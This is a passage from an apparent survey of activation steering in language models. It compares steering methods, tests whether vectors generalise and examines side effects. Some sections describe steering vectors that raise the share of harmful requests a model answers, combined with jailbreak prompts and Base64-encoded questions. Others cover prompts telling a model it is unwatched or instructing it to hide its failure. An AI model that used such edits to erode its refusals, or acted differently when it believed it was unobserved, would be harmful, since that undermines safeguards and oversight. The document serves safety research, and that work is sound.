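| Method | 2B: gain | 2B: spread | 9B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.79 | 0.00 | 1.06 |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
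| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| DiffMean | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| ODESteer | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In the English test, LoReFT gained more with 24 examples than DiffMean did with 144, on both models. The test questions were not identical, but the gap is too wide for the difference to matter much. LoReFT also learns only from the answers that contain the concept, so it used just 12 of the 24. For a developer with few examples, the size of the gain matters most, and averaging activations, as DiffMean does, was not the best use of the data.

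DiffMean's results on the 2B model also depended heavily on the choice of examples, since the spread across example sets was larger than the gain. LoRA's collapse on the 9B model looks like a problem with the settings, because its learning rate there was more than five times the one used for the 2B model, and it did well with all 144 examples.

Prompting needs no examples, only a description of the concept. This advantage would be smaller for a trait that people can recognise in examples but can't easily put into words.

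### How far the rankings reach

Both benchmarks use Gemma 2, a 2024 model family that is small by current standards. The results for Gemma 3 suggest that prompting still ranks first on somewhat larger models, but they also show that the order of the other methods can change quickly.

SteerScope's choice of layer is another weak point. Every method that acts at a single layer acts at layer 20, which is 48% of the way through the 9B model but 77% of the way through the 2B model, and the latter is late for additive steering. On AxBench, DiffMean scored 0.30 at layer 10 of the 2B model and 0.18 at layer 20, so some of its poor performance on that model is due to the layer. LoReFT and LoRA depended less on this choice because they acted at four layers.

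The judge adds some noise. Wu and colleagues checked it for AxBench by having five people each score 30 steered answers. The people's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the judge's and 0.57 with one another's, so people agreed only moderately with the judge, and about as much with each other. Random errors mostly average out over thousands of answers, but a bias towards one method would not. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for such a bias in a small trial with students and found no clear sign of it, though they noticed answers that plainly matched the concept and still got a concept score of 0.

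SteerScope also stops its judged answers at 128 tokens, as AxBench does. That is too short to show whether an edit's effect fades as the answer gets longer, as LoReFT's might, or whether its errors build up. SteerScope allows up to 1,024 tokens for mathematics and for one of the instruction tests, but those tests measure side effects, not whether the concept is still present.

The most serious limit of AxBench and SteerScope is that both reward behaviour that is easy to request and check, such as mentioning apple trees. A prompt that asks for honesty may only make the model sound honest, and a judge who reads the first hundred words may not be able to tell the difference. Prompting's lead on these benchmarks is therefore good evidence about topics and styles, but much weaker evidence about traits that a model can fake.

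## Tests of whether the effect carries over to new inputs

A developer who builds an edit from one set of examples needs to know whether it works on every input of the same kind, and whether it still works when the prompt changes or the task takes another form, such as free text instead of multiple choice. An average benchmark score can hide all three kinds of failure. Most of the detailed evidence concerns CAA, and nearly all of that comes from multiple-choice questions.

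### Inputs of the same kind

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to look closely at how a vector's effect varies from one input to the next. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets, each about one behaviour or opinion, such as seeking power or subscribing to utilitarianism. For each dataset, they built a CAA vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%.

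For each test question, they measured

m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer),

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token. This difference is the log-odds of one answer letter against the other. They measured it at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The line's slope is the steerability.

Suppose one question gives m = −0.8, 0.5 and 1.8 at strengths −1, 0 and 1. Its slope is 1.3, so the vector works as intended. Another question gives 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 at the same strengths. Its slope is −0.3, so adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely. The average slope is 0.5, and someone who saw only the average would conclude that the vector works.

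Every dataset contained a wide range of slopes, including negative ones, and in several datasets the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions. A developer therefore can't rely on the vector for any particular input. A negative slope doesn't always change the model's answer, though, because the shift in log-odds may be too small to change which letter is most likely.

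Part of the variation came from the answer format rather than the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer letters, as CAA requires, but the vectors still worked better when the answer showing the behaviour had a particular letter. The favoured letter was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for a self-awareness dataset. When the options were "Yes" and "No", the vectors' effect also depended on which word matched the behaviour.

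A bias like this can produce the two slopes in the example. Suppose each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour and 0.8 to those of the letter B. The slope is then 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 when B shows the behaviour and 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 when A does. The vector therefore makes the behaviour less likely on half of a balanced dataset, even though part of the vector represents that behaviour. Letters and words explained much of the variation between questions in some of the 40 datasets, but in others most of it was unexplained.

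Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same problem on 36 datasets. The vector lowered the log-odds of the intended answer on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and much the same questions as Tan and colleagues, so their study confirms the earlier result but doesn't show whether it holds for newer models.

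They also tried to fix the problem with better training prompts. Besides supplying the answer letter, as CAA normally does, they added instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or combinations of these. None of the seven designs clearly beat the others. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86.

Braun's follow-up thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compares the designs question by question. The designs tended to succeed on the same datasets but often not on the same questions, and for some designs the correlation across questions was negative. The failures therefore don't come from a fixed set of questions that no vector could steer.

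### What predicts success

Braun and colleagues found two useful signs of whether a behaviour will steer reliably. Both appear in the activations that CAA has already recorded, so they can be checked before using the vector.

One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the vector and the difference from each contrast pair. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity with it of

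(2 × 2) / (√5 × 2) ≈ 0.89.

Suppose two other pairs have differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), which also points along the trait, but each difference has a cosine similarity of only 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with that average. The cosine similarity between the two differences is 0.6 for the pairs that agree and −0.6 for the pairs that don't.

Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects, partly because their differences average to a longer vector. All four differences in the example have the same length, but the pairs that agree average to a vector twice as long, which moves activations twice as far at the same strength. Datasets with higher agreement also had fewer questions on which the vector had the opposite of its intended effect, and a longer vector alone wouldn't explain that.

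The other sign is how well the vector's direction separates activations with the behaviour from those without it. Braun and colleagues project both groups onto that direction and compute

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the groups' means and s₊ and s₋ their standard deviations. If the means are 1 and −1, standard deviations of 0.5 give d′ = 4, with almost no overlap, while standard deviations of 2 give d′ = 1, with a great deal. Higher values went with larger and more reliable effects.

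The thesis also reports that trained classifiers could separate the two groups with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that steered badly. But the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on, and some plane can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours clearly and that CAA merely picks the wrong direction.

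Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search for predictors to six newer models with 3 to 14 billion weights and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it),

where v is the CAA vector and each total adds up the variance in all d entries. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in the individual models. Directional agreement did nearly as well. The correlation for SNR was still 0.74 after they removed differences between datasets, so the ratio also helps to compare layers for the same behaviour.

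To find out why the ratio predicts steerability, they made artificial activations in which they knew the behaviour's true direction. In these, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the CAA vector matched that direction, and was only weakly related to the number of other features present. A plausible reading is that CAA fails when unrelated variation in the examples pulls the average away from the behaviour. However, the ratio's correlation of 0.76 with steerability leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained, and the experiments don't show that improving the ratio would improve steering.

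### How many pairs a stable vector needs

The thesis also measures how many pairs a vector needs to stabilize, by comparing vectors built from small samples with a reference vector built from 500 pairs. For most of the 36 datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are inflated because the samples came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Still, they are far above what pure noise would give, which is about √(150/500) ≈ 0.55 at 150 pairs.

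Vectors for behaviours that steered well stabilised fastest, as expected if the differences between their paired examples agree. But a stable vector does not always steer well. When the training prompts contained instructions and left out the answer letter, ten pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.95 in most datasets, but these vectors steered no better than the rest. Every pair contained the same opposing instructions, which probably made the differences agree almost automatically. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt design than for comparing prompt designs.

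For a behaviour with poor agreement, collecting more pairs mostly gives a more precise estimate of an unreliable direction. CAA needs little data to compute the vector, as is usually claimed, but this is weak evidence of how well the vector will work.

### Good detectors that steer backwards

Good separation can also be misleading, because a vector that separates examples with a concept from those without it may steer the model away from that concept. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* reports such vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B for five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. In Qwen, one vector for wealth-seeking ranked an example with the concept above one without it 97% of the time, yet adding the vector made wealth-seeking answers steadily less likely.

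Unlike the unreliable vectors that Tan and colleagues found, these vectors have an average effect that is the opposite of the intended one, so a developer who notices this can reverse the sign. The researchers selected the three strongest inverted vectors for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, so their results show that such vectors exist across models but not how common they are.

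One test detects inverted steering vectors without generating text. It steers one head and checks how later heads that detect the concept respond. If those heads respond as though the concept had become weaker, the vector is probably inverted. On 45 inverted and 45 normal vectors, the test was right 81% of the time.

Flipping the sign of the suspect vectors improved Inference-Time Intervention, Li and colleagues' method of steering the heads that best detect a concept, in 27 of 30 tests on free text. With Gemma, the original method left the truthfulness score at 0.71 when it was supposed to raise it, and raised it to 0.75 when it was supposed to lower it. With the flipped vectors, the scores were 0.82 and 0.65. Some earlier reports that steering "doesn't work" for a concept may therefore reflect vectors with the wrong sign.

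### Changed prompts

Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors still work when the prompt changes. They built each vector under an ordinary system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and concise assistant, then used it with prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans." In some tests, this sentence came before the user's question. In others, either the system prompt or the user's message encouraged the behaviour while the other discouraged it, and they built a vector under one and applied it under the other.

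To measure transfer from prompt A to prompt B, they divided the slope of the transferred vector by the slope of a vector built for B itself:

relative steerability = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B).

If a transferred vector has a slope of 0.6 and a purpose-built one has a slope of 0.8, relative steerability is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The vectors were scaled to equal length before the comparison, so that a longer vector would not look better merely because it moved activations further.

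Behaviours that steered well under the original prompt usually still steered well under the new ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of slopes was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average the slopes fell, especially for Qwen, and some vectors lost much of their effect. These results are fairly encouraging, though adding one sentence is a mild change compared with the range of prompts in deployment.

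Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The correlation between relative steerability and the gap in behaviour was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This relationship is weak but inconvenient, since people often want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

The choice of behaviour seems to matter more than the choice of model. Slopes for the two models had a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original prompt and 0.59 under changed prompts. These correlations compare only the order of the behaviours, so the size of the effect can still differ greatly between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that many models showed no improvement or got worse. The methods were function vectors and task vectors,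 which extract a task from examples in a prompt, and DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers. The study did not cover CAA, but its results are a reason not to rely on tests of two or three models.

### Stress tests at a fixed strength

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose a strength for each method on held-out questions and kept it fixed throughout, because a developer can't retune a vector for every user. To pass the benchmark, a method must control the behaviour on ordinary inputs, preserve general abilities, and keep at least 80% of its score in the worst stress test.

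In one stress test, the model is told that an AI governance body is evaluating steering vectors. Another changes the option labels from A and B to 1 and 2. A third encodes the question in Base64, which turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. The table shows the average probability of the refusing answer with CAA.

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | CAA, role prompt | CAA, labels 1 and 2 | CAA, Base64 | Lowest share kept |
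|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 83% |

None of the four models passed the first requirement, which includes a probability of at least 0.70 and a gain of at least 0.15. Only Gemma passed the stress requirement, and Ding and colleagues treat it as the one comparatively robust case. But with Base64, all four models fell to about 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Gemma kept a larger share of its starting value only because that value was lower.

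The Base64 results probably reflect the models more than the vectors. If a small model can't decode the question, no edit aimed at its answer will help. The share kept also compares one steered score with another, so it doesn't show whether the vector weakened or the prompt itself changed the model's answers. For example, the role prompt raised the larger Llama's score from 0.75 to 0.86, and the vector may not have contributed to that increase.

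The other changes did less damage. Ding and colleagues ran the same tests on hallucination and on vectors taken from a linear classifier. Changing the labels moved the score by 0.06 or less in 15 of the 16 combinations of model, behaviour and method. In the remaining combination, the score for the classifier's hallucination vector on the smaller Llama fell from 0.83 to 0.68, compared with 0.59 for the unsteered model with the original labels. The role prompt had larger effects, from −0.15 to +0.13. Translating the questions into Chinese also weakened control in some cases. SteerScope similarly found that several edits lost part of their effect outside English.

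In these experiments, the steering effect often persists when the labels change but is hard to predict under role prompts, and several vectors had little effect to begin with. These results support a weaker conclusion than the claim that steering is brittle under mild changes.

The reliability studies barely test the bigger change of format from multiple choice to free text, because Tan, Braun, Bhattarai, Ding and their colleagues all scored answer options. They rely on earlier evidence that results in the two formats usually agree, but Panickssery and colleagues' refusal vector worked on multiple-choice questions and had almost no effect on open-ended ones. A good SNR or d′ is therefore evidence about which answer letters a model picks, and only indirect evidence about what it writes.

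### Representation fine-tuning

Comparable tests of ReFT appear rare. Its main results come from tasks similar to the training tasks, so they don't show how a LoReFT edit would behave on a new kind of task or under a hostile system prompt. The edit could adapt to a new prompt better than a constant vector, or it could respond to unfamiliar activations in unintended ways.

Indirect evidence comes from the interpretability work behind ReFT. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) trained a subspace that carried one intermediate result in Alpaca's computation, namely whether a price lay within a given range. Swapping that part of the activation between inputs changed the answer as predicted about 94% of the time, which matched Alpaca's accuracy on the task. The researchers then tried other price ranges, put extra text before the instructions, and replaced "yes" and "no" with "True" and "False". The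 pattern of results across layers and positions changed little. This suggests that a learned subspace can still work on prompts it wasn't trained on, but LoReFT must compute a useful new value, which is harder than swapping in a known one.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a less favourable result for a simpler trained edit, a single vector added at one layer, on the last prompt token only. The researchers trained the vector on 48,000 examples to help a model predict a number from four integers. It worked on new integers of the same kind. Despite the large training set, it failed when the same integers were written as words, with an R² of −0.13, which is worse than always guessing the average. A fine-tuned model also did poorly, with an R² of 0.16. This was a constant edit tested on an arithmetic task, so LoReFT might do better or worse.

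### Classifier guidance

For guidance to carry over, the scorer must still give useful gradients on prompts unlike those in its training data. Kong and colleagues describe RE-Control as generalising strongly. Ashrafi and colleagues tested RE-Control and their own Pref-CTRL on two datasets that the value functions had not been trained on: PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers 19 kinds of harm, and Nectar, which contains ranked answers from various language models. The table shows how often two judge models preferred the guided response to the reference answer.

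| Value function trained on | Tested on | RE-Control (%) | Pref-CTRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.0 and 73.0 | 83.0 and 75.0 |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.0 and 65.0 | 80.0 and 67.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | 30.7 and 33.7 | 32.3 and 35.7 |

The comparison leaves out the unguided model, so it can't show whether guidance helped on these prompts. A model already good at declining harmful requests might score 80% without guidance. The low figures on Nectar could reflect strong reference answers. Pref-CTRL's lead is also too small to be strong evidence that it works better. The Nectar percentages fit whole numbers of wins out of 300, so a two-point gap would be about six answers.

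The value function trained on Reddit answers did better on a safety dataset than the one trained partly on harmlessness. We would expect the opposite if the gradients carried specific knowledge about harm. Perhaps both functions mostly learned what makes an answer good in general, or perhaps most of the score comes from the underlying model.

*Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) does include an unguided baseline, but it tests a different kind of guidance. A separate module evaluates the model's state and inserts learned "bridge" tokens instead of moving activations along a gradient. The researchers tested it on Llama 3.2 3B with 100 prompts from each of two datasets not used for training. On ToxicChat, harmful responses fell from 67% to 23%, and refusals rose from 17% to 66%. On XSTest, harmful responses fell from 42% to 22%, and refusals rose from 35% to 61%.

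A learned judgement of values can therefore carry over to unfamiliar prompts. But XSTest includes many harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and some of the extra refusals may have been responses to those. A fair test of RE-Control would report the same measures with and without guidance, and count refusals of harmless and harmful prompts separately.

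## Audits of side effects

An edit that works on every new input can still do harm if it changes behaviours the developer did not mean to change. SteerScope averages many such changes into one score, which is useful for ranking methods but not for finding what causes the changes.

### Why an edit spills over

One cause is overlap between directions. A model represents many more features than an activation has entries, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. If the unit vector f is another feature's direction, adding αv changes the activation's projection onto f by α(v · f). In the two-dimensional example, suppose later layers read formality along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding (2, 0) to make the model more flattering also raises formality by 1.2, even though the vector points exactly along the flattery axis. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen,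 Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that features often cluster, and that steering towards a cluster disturbs many of them at once.

Adding a constant vector at every position also changes activations that need no change. An honesty vector, for example, shifts the activations for a chemistry question as much as those for a lie.

Greater strength makes both problems worse. Nguyen and colleagues measure damage as the average squared change in the projections onto other features,

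damage = (h′ − h)ᵀ Σ (h′ − h),

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ over those features. Doubling an edit therefore quadruples the damage. A large enough edit also takes the activation outside the range that later layers normally handle, and the text itself deteriorates. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, call this oversteering, and warn that optimising against an imperfect reward can make it worse.

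### Cross-effects among 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer could predict side effects before steering. They listed 67 behaviours, such as initiative, thoroughness and detecting harmful intent, and computed difference-of-means vectors for them in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, about 50 vectors reliably changed the behaviours they were computed for.

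Ong and colleagues applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts and generated four answers per prompt at each strength. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They measured side effects as the slope of one behaviour's score against the strength of another behaviour's vector. They used only strengths at which the text stayed intact, so their results leave out the damage from oversteering.

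Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant effect, which is roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points over the full range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. In the smallest model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, and steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

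A single pattern, running from terse answers to elaborate ones, explained about 64% of the variation. Many vectors evidently make a model's answers terser or more elaborate, whatever their intended purpose. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the effects, so the judge wasn't simply giving longer answers higher scores. About half of the significant effects hardly changed when the researchers removed the terse-to-elaborate pattern.

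Developers sometimes check for side effects by measuring how similar two steering vectors are. In tests, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative measures explained 23%. One problem is that similarity is the same whichever of the two behaviors is steered, while the side effects often differ. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Effects in the two directions had opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs where both were significant. The signs agreed in the other pairs, so this asymmetry can't be the only reason similarity predicts so little.

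Similarity also ignores what the next few layers do to the vector. To include this, Ong and colleagues fitted a matrix W that predicts an activation four or five layers after the edit from the activation at the edited layer. They also trained a linear probe rⱼ to read behaviour j from the later activation. Both came from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, with no steering. The forecast for the effect of vector vᵢ on behaviour j is

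(Wvᵢ) · rⱼ.

Zero similarity between two behaviours' directions doesn't rule out side effects. Suppose that the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) at both layers. If W maps (1, 0) to (1, −0.5) and (0, 1) to (0.4, 1), steering the first behaviour should suppress the second, while steering the second should promote the first.

The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for behaviours whose effects were withheld from the method. The last row gives the correlation between two halves of the measured data, which is roughly the highest any forecast could reach.

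| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Forecast with W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar measured behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Repeated measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Among the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. Its predictions of the size of an effect were less accurate than predictions based only on how sensitive each behaviour usually is to steering. Ong and colleagues call side effects "remarkably forecastable", which seems too strong for correlations below 0.4. The forecasts could help a developer decide what to test first, but the developer would still need to run the tests.

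The measurements are also open to some doubt. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but human raters who did not know which answers were steered reproduced the judge's ordering for only 4 of 15 main behaviours. People may therefore not notice some of the measured side effects.

### Steering that weakens refusal

A side effect on refusal matters more than one on thoroughness. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested CAA vectors for nine traits, including openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, chosen because they had no explicit connection to refusal. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion weights and gave them harmful requests, either plain or with one of two simple jailbreak prompts.

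Depending on the vector, the share of harmful requests that a model answered rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Most changes were much smaller. Averaged over all vectors and strengths, the share for Qwen2.5 14B moved by about 3 points on plain requests and 16 to 21 points with the jailbreak prompts. For Llama 2 7B, it moved by about 2 points on plain requests and 3 to 5 points with the jailbreak prompts.

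A trait's name poorly predicted the effect of steering towards it. Steering towards openness generally made models answer more harmful requests, while steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them answer fewer. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights strengthened refusal, but it also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

General-knowledge scores gave little warning of these changes. Steering moved the MMLU score by at most 0.5 points in Qwen2.5 3B, 3.2 in the 14B model and 1.5 in the 32B model. The other three models provide weaker evidence that knowledge was unaffected:

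- Llama 2 7B lost up to 8.5 points.
- Qwen2.5 7B changed by up to 12.3 points, but this was a gain from an oddly low starting score of 46.1.
- Gemma 7B scored 22.0 in every test, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, so its score could hardly have revealed a loss.

The larger Qwen models still show that a model's refusals can change a great deal while its MMLU score barely moves. CAA's original MMLU test would also have missed such a change in refusals.

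Li and colleagues attribute the changes to overlap with a refusal direction r, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. With one of the jailbreak prompts, a vector's similarity to r had a correlation between −0.92 and −0.95 with its effect on harmful answers in five of the six models. Each model had only nine vectors, so a few extreme ones could account for much of this. To test the explanation directly, they scaled r to length 1 and removed the overlap from each vector:

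v′ = v − (v · r)r.

Removing the overlap reduced the change in refusal by only 15–25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. If the overlap were the only cause, the change should have disappeared. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal has more than one direction, or that later layers restore what was removed.

Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. They tested about 50 mostly everyday behaviours without jailbreak prompts, which may explain why their results differ from the other study's. Both studies suggest that a vector can change refusal even when it has no overlap with the refusal direction, so developers have to test refusal itself.

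*SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark by Siu and colleagues, covers nine safety perspectives, including refusal, bias and hallucination. They report that intervening on one safety behaviour routinely affects others, which they call "entanglement".

### Honesty steering in a 70-billion-weight model

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* that *SteeringSafety* does not check whether steered text remains coherent. They studied coherence and general abilities together in Llama 3.3 70B. In some tests a system prompt told the model to hide its own failure, and in others to be dismissive towards someone in distress. They then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

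For each trait, they trained a linear classifier on the model's good and bad answers to 50 prompts. Let ρ be a token's projection onto the classifier's direction and m the boundary between bad and good. They compared three edits:

- Fixed addition adds the same vector to every token.
- Target steering moves every token with ρ < m to a set value s and leaves the others unchanged.
- Mirror steering adds 2α(m − ρ) to the projection of every token with ρ < m and leaves the others unchanged.

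The trait scores run from 0 to 100.

| Edit | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Fixed addition | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target steering | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror steering | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Target steering toward honesty lowered MMLU scores by 16 points, while steering toward compassion lowered them by only 4. The honesty classifier had learned its boundary from honest and dishonest answers, so its training did not determine where a chemistry question should fall. In Llama, ordinary text fell near or below the boundary, and target steering corrected it as if it were dishonest. The same method did not reduce Qwen3.6 27B's abilities.

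The corrections were also very large. The best setting for honesty put s 36 standard deviations above the mean for honest answers. An example with m = 1 and s = 10 shows why this hurts neutral tokens. Target steering moves a token at 0.9, just below the boundary, to 10, while mirror steering with α = 1 moves it to 1.1. A clearly dishonest token at −3 moves to 10 with target steering and to 5 with mirror steering. Mirror steering therefore makes only small changes to tokens just below the boundary, which need little correction.

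Mirror steering preserved MMLU scores best, but it also restored the least honesty, so part of its advantage may come from weaker steering. For compassion, it scored only 4 points lower on the trait than target steering and had almost no effect on MMLU.

Some damage appeared only in longer conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering, fixed addition made the text less coherent, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response rose from about 4% to 18%.

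A loss of ability can also look like successful steering. In the game Among Us, some players have to deceive the others to win. When Herbster and colleagues steered the deceivers towards honesty, the other side's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. They attribute the rise to honesty, saying that neither method measurably reduced the model's abilities. But target steering had lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of those deceivers may have played worse, and the result for mirror steering is easier to trust.

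### Ways to limit the damage

Some researchers change the model instead of the edit. Stickland and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, fine-tune the model to give its usual answers while random steering vectors disturb it. The training minimises

average over v of KL(model steered with v ‖ original model),

where KL is the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities. The strengths are random, and some training batches have no steering, which helps the model to keep its normal abilities. In theory, this could teach the model to ignore useful vectors too, although Stickland and colleagues report that it worked out differently in practice. They did find it difficult to keep the unsteered model's performance intact. The method also needs a rank-128 LoRA, so it gives up one of steering's main attractions, which is leaving the weights alone.

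Nguyen and colleagues keep the weights fixed and choose a less damaging edit. Their method, COAST, preserves the activation's length and sets a required cosine similarity with the steering direction. Among the activations that meet both conditions, it searches for the one that causes the least damage according to the formula above. Nobody can list all of a model's features, so COAST replaces Σ with the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. Changes along directions that the model uses heavily then count as more damaging.

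In tests that steered models towards complying with harmful requests, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate on unrelated tasks than models steered equally successfully with plain addition. Most of this gain seems to come from rotating the activation instead of adding to it, because COAST's average accuracy was within 0.33 points of a simple unweighted rotation's in each of four models, higher in two and lower in two.

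Nguyen and colleagues also report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their measure of damage and accuracy on all six tests. But they got these data by varying the steering strength, and any measure that grows with strength would show a similar correlation. The result is therefore weak evidence that the weighting identifies the right directions to protect.

Another option is to edit fewer tokens. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) add a vector to only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. As in LoReFT, the edit affects the response through attention. They train the vector and its strength together because a vector designed to be added to every token does not work well when restricted to the prompt.

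The table shows accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems while each method was used to bring an unrelated concept into the answer. Both vectors come from the same kind of training.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector at every token | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |

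Editing only the prompt avoided most of the loss in accuracy. On the Gemma models, it steered less well on these long prompts, scoring 0.36 and 0.49 out of 2, against 0.66 and 0.64 for the vector at every token. On Qwen, it had both higher accuracy and a higher steering score, 1.04 against 0.75. Prompting still had the highest accuracy and steering scores on all three models, but it also lost 4 to 18 points of accuracy, so some of the loss comes from the task itself. A model that has to mention a bridge while doing arithmetic will probably make more mistakes.

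Entesari and colleagues address side effects in reward-driven steering, a close relative of classifier guidance. For each prompt, their method, MISVO, repeatedly generates responses, scores them with a reward model and adjusts a separate vector u for each position in the response. It edits the last layer and subtracts a penalty proportional to

½uᵀFu,

which is half the variance of the changes that u makes to the token scores, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities. Raising every token's score equally costs nothing, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

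For small edits, this penalty approximates the KL divergence from the original model. With two equally likely tokens, raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.005, almost exactly the divergence. For changes of 1, the penalty is 0.5 but the divergence is 0.33.

On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-weight model, the penalty cut the total divergence from 162.2 to 47.5, while the reward rose from 9.31 to 9.60. Penalising only the length of u reduced the divergence to 0.92, but the reward fell to 8.39, below the 8.89 from choosing the best of 256 ordinary responses. Weighting the penalty by u's effect on the probabilities therefore seems useful. However, the same reward model guided and scored the responses, so a higher reward may not mean better text. MISVO also generated 256 responses per prompt, which is a lot of computation for a method meant to run while the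 model is in use.

### How fine-tuning compares

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's abilities and weaken its safety training. Comparing its side effects with those of steering requires the same data and the same tests, and few experiments use both. SteerScope comes closest because it trains LoRA and the steering methods on the same concepts and runs the same eleven side-effect tests on them.

The experiments by Hsu, Sun and their colleagues also ran the same tests on fine-tuning and steering methods. In both sets of experiments, fine-tuning did some of the worst damage, but the steering methods had extra examples to learn from.

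Activation edits do not always cause less forgetting than weight updates. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, LoReFT harmed mathematical performance, while LoRA trained on the same data barely changed it. The audits by Ong, Li and their colleagues did not run the same tests on fine-tuned models, so their figures can't show which approach has more side effects.

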